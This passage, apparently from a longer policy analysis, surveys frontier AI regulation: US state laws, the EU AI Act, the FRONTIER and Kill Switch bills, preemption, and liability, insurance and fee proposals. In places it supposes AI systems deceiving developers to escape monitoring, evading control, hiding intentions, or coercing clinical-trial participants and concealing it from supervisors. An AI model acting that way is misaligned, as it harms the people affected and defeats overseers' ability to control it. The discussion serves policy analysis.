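A licence requirement can take effect earliest, because a developer can't begin training a model until an official is satisfied. The company has to show that the project is safe enough, and harmless projects have to wait along with dangerous ones. If officials instead have the power to halt training, the company may carry on until an official shows that the project is dangerous. This burdens harmless projects much less, but the official has to notice the danger in time. Officials would learn of it mainly through plans, reports and audits, so most proposals for a halting power include them.

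### The laws already passed

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI safety, and the European Union's AI Act has a chapter on it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on plans and reports. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) identifies Illinois's SB 315 as the only one of the three state laws that requires third-party audits. The table also includes SB 813, a 2025 California bill that took a voluntary approach, and the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill.

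| Measure | Whom it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
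| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of similar size | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, duties for systemic risk | General-purpose models on the EU market, normally those above 10^25 operations | Test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
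| California, SB 813 (as introduced) | Developers that volunteer | Meet the standards of a private certifier approved by the state, in return for protection in some injury suits | Loss of certification | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Publish reports on models; report incidents; larger companies also need a framework, audits and, for the very largest, a licensed assessor | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order | Bill; frameworks due a year after enactment |

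California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model helps create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow this definition closely. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, with effects large enough to matter across the European market. It lists effects on "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole".

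None of these definitions mentions third parties. In California, fifty deaths in one incident count the same whether the victims were customers or strangers, and whether or not they knew the risk. But the events on California's list mostly hurt people other than the user, since someone who builds a weapon or launches a cyberattack usually aims it at others. The single-incident requirement also excludes typical consumer harms. If a companion chatbot contributed to a hundred suicides over two years, the deaths would probably fall under California's chatbot law instead. The European definition is broader because it includes fundamental rights, which both users and strangers can lose.

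These laws differ in how much of a model's development they cover. SB 53 requires large developers to address internal use of their models in their frameworks and to send summaries of the risks from that use to the state. The European duties apply to models that a company places on the market, but the company must also assess risks from their development. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends.

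### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (House of Representatives, 2026). The bill grew out of their June draft, the Great American AI Act, and would be the first federal law of this kind. Its definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but it adds help with cyber weapons to the list of dangerous conduct and excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

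The bill divides developers into three groups. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, which is ten times the threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill. All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model when they release it and tell a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security about critical incidents. These include theft of a model, loss of control over one, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

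A large frontier developer is a company that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would have to publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. An independent auditor would check every year that the company was following the framework. The heaviest duties would fall on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Each would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the under secretary, to judge whether its precautions were adequate.

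"Adequate" in the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This resembles the last condition of the FTC's unfairness test, except that the bill also counts benefits and harms to people other than consumers. A developer could hire a lenient assessor, but an assessor may lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to fall short of this standard. That threat matters because the bill protects assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

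If an assessor concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the secretary could issue it without warning if there was no time to give one. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding of danger. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

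This power could stop training, but it is much narrower than the charters in Sanders and Casar's bill. The government has to show an imminent danger, whereas a company seeking a charter would need approval before it started. The section would also be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If Yudkowsky is right that a dangerous system might hide its intentions, the secretary may never see the evidence needed for an order.

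The size thresholds also have a weakness. A company counts as large under the bill only if it has substantial revenue, but danger during development doesn't depend on sales. A developer could spend $20 billion on training a superintelligence, sell nothing, and have no duty to write a framework or hire an auditor unless its affiliates' revenue took it over the limit. It would still be subject to incident reporting and emergency orders. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a developer with a more efficient method that needed fewer than 10^26 operations could fall outside the law altogether.

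Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. It would require companies developing advanced AI to keep a working way to suspend or shut down their systems, which could include cutting off users (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if a system caused certain catastrophic incidents (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would let an official halt a model, and the Kill Switch Act would ensure that the company was technically able to comply. A shutdown after an incident can limit the damage, but it would not help if the first incident killed everyone.

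### Who may regulate development

The most disputed part of the Obernolte-Trahan package is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The June draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*). States could still have regulated how people use AI, and the draft exempted generally applicable laws and common-law remedies, such as negligence suits.

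The version introduced in July covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date. States could not impose new requirements on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The ban on state audit rules also covers any certificate or approval a state might require before training. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of the clause. States would keep laws that protect minors from harm caused by the use of AI. They would also keep consumer protection, civil rights, privacy and criminal laws on the use of AI, as long as those laws did not dictate how developers train, test or release models. California's chatbot law would therefore probably survive mostly intact, but its frontier law would not.

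This division is nearly the same as the one between buyers and third parties. States would continue to protect people who use AI, while the federal government would take over the main rules that protect everyone else from its development. A good argument for this is that a model trained in California can harm people in Ohio. A developer also trains a model once for the whole country, so one state's rule on training affects all the others. Yudkowsky's principle that law should reach as far as the danger also supports federal rules over state ones, although it supports a treaty even more.

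The argument assumes that the federal rules would be at least as strong as the ones they replaced. On 16 June, more than 200 state legislators, from both parties in nearly equal numbers, asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They warned that it would limit their ability to act while AI was advancing quickly. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought the preemption made it worse than nothing as written.

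Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replied that Bullock had overlooked the word "model". The draft would stop states from regulating the development of AI models, but they could still regulate the far larger number of companies that build applications on top of those models. This fairly corrects the claim that the preemption was sweeping, but it does little to answer the concern about existential risk, because that danger would arise from training frontier models.

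The exception for general laws wouldn't protect the state frontier laws either. LawAI, a legal research institute, says that experts disagree about what "generally applicable" means in these proposals, but that a court would probably not apply the term to SB 53, which singles out AI companies.

Industry groups argue that many different state AI laws would be expensive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate is for preempting state AI laws in general, whereas the FRONTIER Act's clause would remove only a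 few laws that apply to a handful of companies.

### After the November elections

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte still hoped in September for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Democrats then won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, which gave Trahan a reason to rewrite the bill. On 19 November she released an outline that would make federal law a minimum and let states keep stricter rules. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement, which can take place entirely inside a company.

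Like the bill to ban superintelligence, the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. Lieu plans to push for his bill again. In early December, lawmakers still had no clear consensus on which ideas would go into a final law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and they disagreed about preemption. Democrats will need Republican votes, because most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. President Trump has said he wants the industry to police itself, and in March the White House asked for a national standard that was "minimally burdensome".

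States may act sooner. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and under Trahan's new outline any stricter laws they passed would remain in force. If Congress passes nothing, no federal statute will preempt those laws, and developers will be subject to whatever the states enact.

### Amodei's case for a slower pace

Some of the pressure for rules has come from the companies themselves. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that the industry should slow the development of more capable AI. He wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman promised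 that OpenAI would match it. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk said they agreed with Amodei.

His steps fit the externality argument because no company can take the later ones alone. A developer that slows down by itself is alone in losing customers and researchers, while everyone on Earth shares the benefit, which may be small because a rival can carry on. If all the leading developers slow down together, none falls behind the others. But American antitrust law makes competitors wary of agreeing to hold back their products, and a private agreement lasts only as long as every company finds it useful. A government could solve both problems by setting a common limit, provided that foreign developers faced one too.

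Slowing down is a weaker remedy than a ban, and it reduces the danger only if somebody uses the extra time well. Researchers might learn to control stronger systems, or legislators might pass rules. In the example at the start of this section, more time would help if it lowered the harm that remains after a precaution from 60 to 5. If no amount of research could do that, slowing down would only delay the harm.

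Embedding evaluators is the easiest step to carry out, and they could see problems during training that a test before release would miss. But the company can end the arrangement as long as it is voluntary. The same is true of the accord that Amodei, Altman and other executives signed at the White House two weeks later. Binding rules would keep the evaluators in place even when their findings cost the company money.

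### Rules that suit the companies asking for them

Critics of regulation have long been suspicious of industries that ask for it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Established companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than newcomers can. A $5 million audit takes 1% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million a year, but only 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. A licensing requirement can protect incumbents even more, because officials may refuse a rival a licence. The 2023 paper that proposed considering licences had 24 authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, although not all 24 necessarily endorsed every claim in it.

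Trump made almost the opposite complaint about Amodei's essay. WLRN reports that he asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and that he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax. Stigler's theory suggests that leaders ask for rules they expect their companies to survive. Neither complaint is evidence of whether the danger is real. A factory owner who calls for mandatory filters may hope to ruin a smaller competitor, but the smoke still reaches the neighbours. The owner's motive is a good reason to check who has to buy the filters and whether they work.

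On that test, the existing rules do fairly little to keep newcomers out. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act put most of their duties on companies that are already large, and a start-up that never trains a frontier model has no duties under either. The objection applies more strongly to pacing, because a common limit on the speed of development would tend to preserve companies' current ranking. A newcomer that might have overtaken Anthropic or OpenAI would have to slow down along with them. The strength of the objection depends largely on whether the limit applies only to the most advanced models or also to companies catching up.

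The companies could also benefit by accepting mild federal rules to escape stricter state ones. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Hendrix (2026) reports that two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft. That draft would have created a single national rulebook. Trahan's new outline keeps the federal duties but lets states add to them, so any company or trade group that supported the bill mainly because it would preempt state rules now has much less reason to support it.

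## The case for making developers pay for the risk they impose

Under a ban or a safety rule, officials decide what a developer may do. Some economists and lawyers would leave that decision to the developer but make it pay for the risk it puts on other people.

In the earlier example, a model worth 50 imposed an expected harm of 80 on strangers. If the developer had to pay for that harm, it would spend 10 on a precaution that cut the harm to 5. If the precaution cut the harm only to 60, the developer would drop the project. The right charge therefore works like a safety rule when precautions reduce the harm enough, and otherwise like a ban. Officials don't have to choose the precautions, but someone has to estimate the harm.

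### What bystanders can already claim

Courts impose charges of this kind through tort law, which covers most civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. A careless driver who runs over a pedestrian has to pay, although the two had no dealings before the accident. Manufacturers can owe money to strangers too. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the Supreme Court of California allowed people to sue the maker of an allegedly defective car that had hit theirs. The judges thought bystanders deserved, if anything, more protection than buyers, because buyers have a chance to inspect the product.

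The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would build AI policy around tort suits. He contrasts AI with carbon dioxide, which governments can sensibly tax because every ton does about the same damage and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car. With AI, he expects victims to be able to trace most harms to a specific system and its developer. Two models of the same size may also pose very different risks, so a tax on size would charge careful and careless developers the same amount.

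Weil would also replace negligence with strict liability. In most accident cases, the injurer pays only if they failed to take reasonable care. Under that rule, a developer that followed the industry's usual practices might owe nothing, even though nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. Under strict liability, which American courts already apply to abnormally dangerous activities, the developer would pay however careful it had been. It would therefore gain by discovering a precaution that no other company uses.

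American law on liability for frontier AI is unsettled. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reported in October 2026 that Congress was unlikely to resolve it soon. Some people in government and the industry opposed shielding developers from lawsuits because they thought the threat of being sued made companies manage their risks.

### Lawsuits afterwards or rules beforehand

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that whether lawsuits or safety rules control a danger better depends partly on four things: whether companies or officials know more about the danger, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a suit, and what each system costs to run.

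The case for liability is stronger when companies know more than officials about the risks, because a company that expects to pay damages will use what it knows to choose precautions. Developers know more than officials about their own models, but nobody has experience of superintelligence, so their advantage is smaller on extinction than on ordinary faults. A developer that thinks the danger is imaginary will also take no precautions against it, however large the damages would be.

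Liability is also usually cheaper than inspection, because courts spend money only after an accident, while inspectors have to visit every company, including those that would never have hurt anyone. That saving is no reason to prefer liability for extinction, since no courts would be left to hear claims. Inspection would also be cheaper than usual, because only a handful of companies train frontier models.

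The remaining two factors count heavily against liability. A company can avoid being sued if its victims can't tell who harmed them, or if the harm appears only after the company has closed. After extinction there would be no victims to bring a case, no court to hear it and no company to pay.

Shavell concluded that the state should rely mainly on liability to control typical torts, but should directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) then analyzed a case where regulators don't know the risk exactly and companies sometimes avoid paying in full. In that case, neither liability nor regulation alone reduces the risk by the right amount, and using both is generally best. Liability can't help reduce the risk of extinction, however, unless someone finds a way to collect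 payment before the harm occurs.

### Damages nobody could collect

Liability becomes a weaker deterrent even for harms far smaller than human extinction, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 million, so it would turn down a $2 million precaution that removed the whole danger. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay the damages it might owe.

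Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. An insurer that had to cover the full $100 billion would charge at least $100 million for the risk, and the company would buy the $2 million precaution to lower its premium. But this works only up to the amount that insurers will cover. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil put the largest policies at around $10 billion. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million when they price small reductions in the risk of death, so a $10 billion policy would cover about 1,000 deaths.

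The largest developers could pay for more than that themselves. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece from October 2026, cites a valuation of nearly $2 trillion for Anthropic in its planned sale of shares. If victims could collect the full amount, it would cover 200,000 deaths. In practice they would collect far less, because the company's share price would collapse after it caused that many deaths. Eight billion deaths would cost 40,000 times the full valuation.

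### Charging for accidents that people survive

Weil accepts that no court could collect damages for the worst outcomes, so he would have courts charge companies for that risk in advance. When a company's system causes a smaller accident that reveals such a risk, the court would award punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss.

He imagines a company that lets an AI system run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages total $10 million. The jury also finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe too large to insure, with an average cost of $1 trillion. The expected harm is 0.2% of $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Split among the participants, that would give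 each another $20 million.

In the example, the company pays only because its system failed in a way that people survived. Suppose ten companies each run the same 0.2% risk and only one has such an accident. Together they impose $20 billion of expected harm, and a $2 billion award recovers a tenth of it. In the interview with AXRP, Weil said that courts should spread the liability for unrealised catastrophes across the cases they do hear. Here, the court would have to charge that one company $20 billion. The rarer survivable accidents are, the bigger each award has to be, until it is also too big to collect.

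Weil concedes that his method works badly if such warning shots are unlikely, and that the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents might do little to prevent catastrophes. A system of the kind Yudkowsky fears would hide its intentions until nobody could stop it, so no lawsuit would come first. But some failures do give a warning, such as the break-ins during tests that National Law Review's *Rogue AI* (2026) recounts. Under Weil's rule, the organisations that the AI systems broke into could ask a jury to consider how much worse the same failure might have been.

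Punitive damages would face legal obstacles. American courts normally award them only for malice or recklessness, which the victims of an AI accident could seldom prove. Courts also hesitate to set punitive damages at a high multiple of ordinary damages, and in the clinical trial the multiple is 200. Legislatures could drop the requirement of malice, but they could not remove the limit on the multiple, because it comes from the Constitution's due process clause.

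Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds the practical objections that accidents that reliably indicate a larger danger may be hard to find, and that courts' estimates of that danger would vary widely. A developer facing such erratic awards might conclude that lawyers were a better investment than safety research. Weil answers that any policy on AI needs an estimate of the risk, and that a jury makes its estimate later than a regulator would, after seeing how the system failed. He thinks juries need only be right on average. That standard is reasonable for road accidents, where experience eventually exposes a consistent error, but later cases would not reveal that juries had consistently put the chance of extinction ten times too low.

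Weil's method also does not cover some of the harm from racing. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese laboratories catch up, and OpenAI then rushed and caused an accident, Weil doubts that a court could hold Meta responsible. He would use other measures for such cases, possibly including direct regulation of openly published models.

### Hanson's formula

In *Foom Liability* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson proposed charging for near misses. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI improves itself so fast that it escapes control before its owners react. Hanson worried about this less than many others, and he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the danger was real and cost little if it wasn't. He pointed out that the scenario requires many things to go wrong together, so for every disaster there should be many near misses, such as an AI trying to hide its plans and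 failing.

He would apply strict liability to such accidents, require developers to carry insurance, and set the damages by a formula:

D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed sum, and F is a multiplier greater than 1. N is how many of eight danger signs contributed to the accident. Seven concern the AI: it improved itself, acted as an agent, handled a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole from others. The eighth is that its owners monitored it negligently.

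Suppose M is $1 million, F is 2, and Weil's clinical trial shows three signs: agency, deception and negligent monitoring. The company would owe ($1 million + $10 million) × 2³ = $88 million. With all eight signs, it would owe $11 million × 2⁸, or about $2.8 billion. Because the damages double with each sign, a developer gains most by preventing the accidents that come closest to the full disaster.

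Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries, and an insurer could calculate its exposure under his formula much more easily than under Weil's. But in his AXRP interview, Weil called the formula fairly arbitrary. It gives every sign the same weight, and a jury would still have to decide whether a system counts as self-improving if it only helped write some of its successor's code.

The result also depends heavily on F. If F is 6, the trial with three signs costs the company about $2.4 billion, close to the total in Weil's version. A legislature choosing between 2 and 6 has to judge how often accidents with three signs would have become catastrophes, the same estimate Weil asks the jury to make. Most of the disagreement about the danger would therefore reappear in arguments about M and F, although Hanson hoped that people who disagreed could accept the formula and argue only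 about those two values. Even so, Yudkowsky said in a response Hanson quotes, "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping."

### Paying everyone in advance

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, proposes "apocalypse insurance", under which developers would pay the people they put at risk before any accident happens. An ordinary insurance policy against the end of the world would cost developers very little, because the insurer would never have to pay a claim.

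He argues that even a strict libertarian could accept this arrangement. Planes fly over people's houses and occasionally crash, and an airline could in principle pay each resident a tiny sum for the danger. If the airline's gain is large and the risk is small, both sides benefit. In his view, a company that keeps the gains from a gamble while strangers bear the losses is committing a kind of theft.

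The blogger Scott Alexander tried to work out the bill:

1. He took the chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 as 0.38%, an estimate from forecasters with strong records.
2. He valued the world at 20 years of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. At about $100 trillion a year, that makes $2,000 trillion.
3. The expected loss is 0.0038 × $2,000 trillion = $7.6 trillion.
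4. If AI companies paid this in 77 equal yearly instalments until 2100, they would owe roughly $100 billion a year.

That is about $12 a year for each of the world's eight billion people. Alexander said his figure was far too low because it left out the value of human life. At $10 million per life, a 0.38% risk costs $38,000 per person, and the yearly bill rises to nearly $4 trillion. Agencies in countries poorer than the US would use less than this American figure of $10 million, but the choice of what to count and how to value it can still change the bill about fortyfold. The bill also rises in proportion to the probability. Alexander noted that even someone with a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year, and he wasn't sure whether that was absurd or fair.

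Alexander's main objection was to the form of payment. Soares had suggested that developers could pay partly in shares of the value their technology would create. Alexander imagined OpenAI promising to keep 10% of the universe and give humanity the rest. When its insurance bill arrived, it could offer to keep 9% instead. One percent of the universe is worth far more than $100 billion, so the company would count as having paid in full without making the world any safer. But if the rules forbade such promises, the bill might stop a project that had a 0.38% chance of killing everyone and a 99% chance of creating a permanent utopia.

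Soares agreed that the proposal was underspecified and said he had meant it as a principle, not a policy. His principle was that a company that risks other people's lives and property without being able to cover the loss is taking something from them, and if everyone would die, it has to pay them beforehand. He had already written that he didn't expect the world to adopt such a scheme. He supports a shutdown enforced by states because states already exist, while there is no worldwide system for billing developers.

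The principle behind his argument rebuts the claim that only enemies of free markets could object to what developers are doing, but there are two problems with putting a price on the risk. He suggested that society might learn the size of the risk from prediction markets, in which people bet real money on future events, but nobody who bet on extinction could collect. And some people would refuse the risk at any price. A government could set a payment and let the developer proceed anyway, but those people would not have agreed to the trade, and whether the money makes up for that is a moral question.

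### Where an insurance mandate would help

Ordinary insurers could still cover disasters that leave someone to pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks whether compulsory cover would make frontier developers safer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer but didn't fund the research. Insurance can easily make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for its accidents. It reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and premiums more than make up for this. That can happen only if something was already distorting the company's decisions.

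Trout finds four such distortions in frontier AI. Safety research has high upfront costs and competitors can copy the results, so every company does too little of it. Competition for customers also leaves little money for preventing rare dangers, because customers will notice if a chatbot makes fewer mistakes but not if it is less likely to cause a catastrophe. A single disaster could ruin the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power, yet each company pays for its own precautions. Finally, founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

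All four are strongest for catastrophes that harm third parties. Third parties can't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere, as buyers can, so an insurer has more risky behavior to correct.

Trout was surprised to find that being judgment-proof, or unable to pay damages in full, was not the main problem for the largest companies. Even a company with several policies seems to get at most $20 billion of cover, and Alphabet or Microsoft could pay that much without insurance, though smaller start-ups might not survive it. But AI could cause more harm than insurers will cover. At the American rate of $10 million per death, $20 billion pays for 2,000 deaths. The finding therefore holds for large accidents but does little to weaken the concern about catastrophes that would bankrupt any company.

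The effect of an insurance mandate would depend on its design. Trout expects little from one that applied to many companies and everyday harms, required about $100 million of cover, and let insurers exclude catastrophes. The biggest developers would meet it through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and so have little reason to restrain it. Trout prefers a mandate that applies to the few companies at the frontier, requires at least $2 billion of cover against named catastrophes, and bans both captives and exclusions for catastrophes.

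Commercial insurers would probably refuse to sell that much cover. In October 2026 Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reported that the reinsurer Munich Re offered up to $50 million of cover against errors by AI models. The head of another AI insurer said multibillion-dollar cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Insurers are also narrowing ordinary policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* counts 2,369 exclusions for generative AI that insurers had filed across 49 states by mid-2026. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

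Trout would therefore press developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they refused, the government would make existing insurers share the risk in a pool. Both approaches have a precedent in nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers, inspects power plants and bases premiums partly on what it finds. An AI insurer of this kind would have no competitors, so it could pay for safety research without a rival benefiting.

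A monopoly insurer would need to operate under a suitable liability rule. If developers were liable only for negligence, and courts measured negligence by the industry's usual practices, the insurer could save money by keeping those practices lax. Strict liability removes that incentive. Insurers have also handled familiar dangers better than unfamiliar ones. The attacks of 11 September 2001 caught them by surprise, and affordable terrorism cover then disappeared until the government intervened.

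Trout accepts that commercial insurance cannot cover extinction, but hopes that precautions against lesser catastrophes would also prevent it. Weil and Hanson make the same assumption about near misses. The assumption is plausible if a developer is careless about everything, but it fails if a system behaves well until it can kill everyone, because an insurer would see years without a claim and lower the premium.

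### Who sets the probability

The proposals differ less in who pays than in who has to estimate the danger, and when.

| Proposal | When the developer pays | Who estimates the catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | After the harm | Nobody; the court adds up actual losses |
| Weil | After a survivable accident | The jury, once it has seen the failure |
| Hanson | After a survivable accident | The legislature, when it chooses M and F |
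| Insurance mandate | In yearly premiums | The insurer, up to the limit of the policy |
| Soares | Before any harm | Left open |
| Trout (2024) | Before each training run | A panel of experts, at regular intervals |

The last scheme, Trout's, is the most complete attempt to price the risk of extinction in advance. The government would charge developers a fee for every training run above a certain size, based on how likely a panel of experts, including the developers, thought various disasters were. Because developers would want to understate the danger, most of the panel would be independent, and the government could ignore a company's own answers when setting its fee. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would pay experts whose answers turned out to be more common than the panel had predicted, which under certain conditions makes honesty the best strategy. The method can reveal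 what experts believe without showing whether they are right.

Trout calls the fee insurance but acknowledges that the government couldn't pay damages after an extinction either. For that risk, the fee is effectively a tax. The fee would also cover models that a company never deployed, whereas Weil's insurance requirement would apply only at deployment.

The Common Dreams article argues that only licences, tests and a power to halt development can deal with extinction, because liability, insurance and compensation funds all assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards. This overlooks fees that companies pay beforehand. But those fees are also ex ante regulation, because a developer that can't start training until it has paid is in effect buying a licence. In the interview with AXRP, Weil suggested a similar system, in which a regulator would decide how much insurance a developer needed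 instead of whether it could release a model.

A price has an advantage over a yes-or-no licence, because a company with a very valuable project can go ahead and one with a marginal project will stop. Weil also argues that pricing requires less knowledge than regulation, since a regulator has to know both how large the risk is and what to do about it. That is true of damages after an accident, but less true of a fee charged in advance. The nuclear industry once paid fees for government cover that depended only on a plant's maximum output, which, as Trout points out, gave operators no reason to reduce risk in other ways. A fee on AI training that depended only on computing power would have the same fault. To reward precautions, whoever sets the fee has to judge how much each one would reduce the expected harm, as a regulator would when writing a safety rule.

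## The case for relying on existing law and regulating only uses

Supporters of the fourth position doubt that officials can judge in advance how dangerous a model is or how much a precaution would help. They would let companies build the models they want and punish anyone who uses them to cause harm, mostly under existing laws.

### Punishing whoever swings the hammer

*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), published on the website of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is the best-known version of this argument. Perault argues that governments have usually regulated what people do with a technology rather than how engineers make it. No single law covers how to build a computer, but using one to commit a crime is punishable. Legislators likewise punish attacks with hammers but don't tell factories how to make them. American law also left engineers free to develop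 the protocols behind web pages and email, and held people responsible for what they did with them.

a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* calls regulating development a "bank shot" because it aims at the harm indirectly. For example, a state that wants less fraud can prosecute fraudsters, or it can require every company whose software might help a fraudster to assess that risk in writing. The assessments cost money even at companies whose tools nobody misuses, and a fraudster can still use a tool that passed.

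Regulating uses also avoids the difficulty of defining AI. A law against fraud doesn't need to define it, because the law covers fraud by any means. A law on frontier models has to specify which models it covers, and Perault objects to classifying them by "the math" that engineers use to create them. Thresholds based on computing power do roughly that, and more efficient methods can produce capable models that fall below them. Definitions based on dangerous abilities leave developers unsure whether the law covers a model until they have trained it.

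Perault's other main concern is start-ups, which the firm calls "Little Tech". Because audits and paperwork burden small companies most, rules on development could leave buyers with fewer companies to choose from. This is a good objection to rules that cover every developer, but a weaker one to California's SB 53, which mostly applies to large companies.

The firm invests in AI start-ups, so it stands to gain if they face fewer rules. It replies that its funds last 10 to 20 years and would lose money if unsafe products destroyed public trust. That is a fair answer to the suspicion that it wants a quick profit, but not to the externality argument. A fund can lose no more than it invested, while an accident could do far more damage to other people.

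Perault's history also leaves out technologies that states control before anyone uses them. An American company needs a licence to build a nuclear reactor, and a laboratory has to register before it may keep certain deadly germs. An accident at either could hurt people outside. An unused hammer doesn't pose that kind of risk, so whether AI is more like a hammer or a germ depends partly on what can go wrong before its developer releases it.

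The firm supports some rules about models. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* includes extra protection for children, more money for enforcement and an "AI model facts" label, like the one on packaged food, that would show buyers who built a model, when they released it and what it is for. The firm also wants Congress rather than the states to lead on any rules for development, because models cross state lines. It suggests that a federal office could test whether models can help with weapons of mass destruction or can evade human control, but it doesn't propose making release depend on the results.

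### Risk beyond what existing tools already pose

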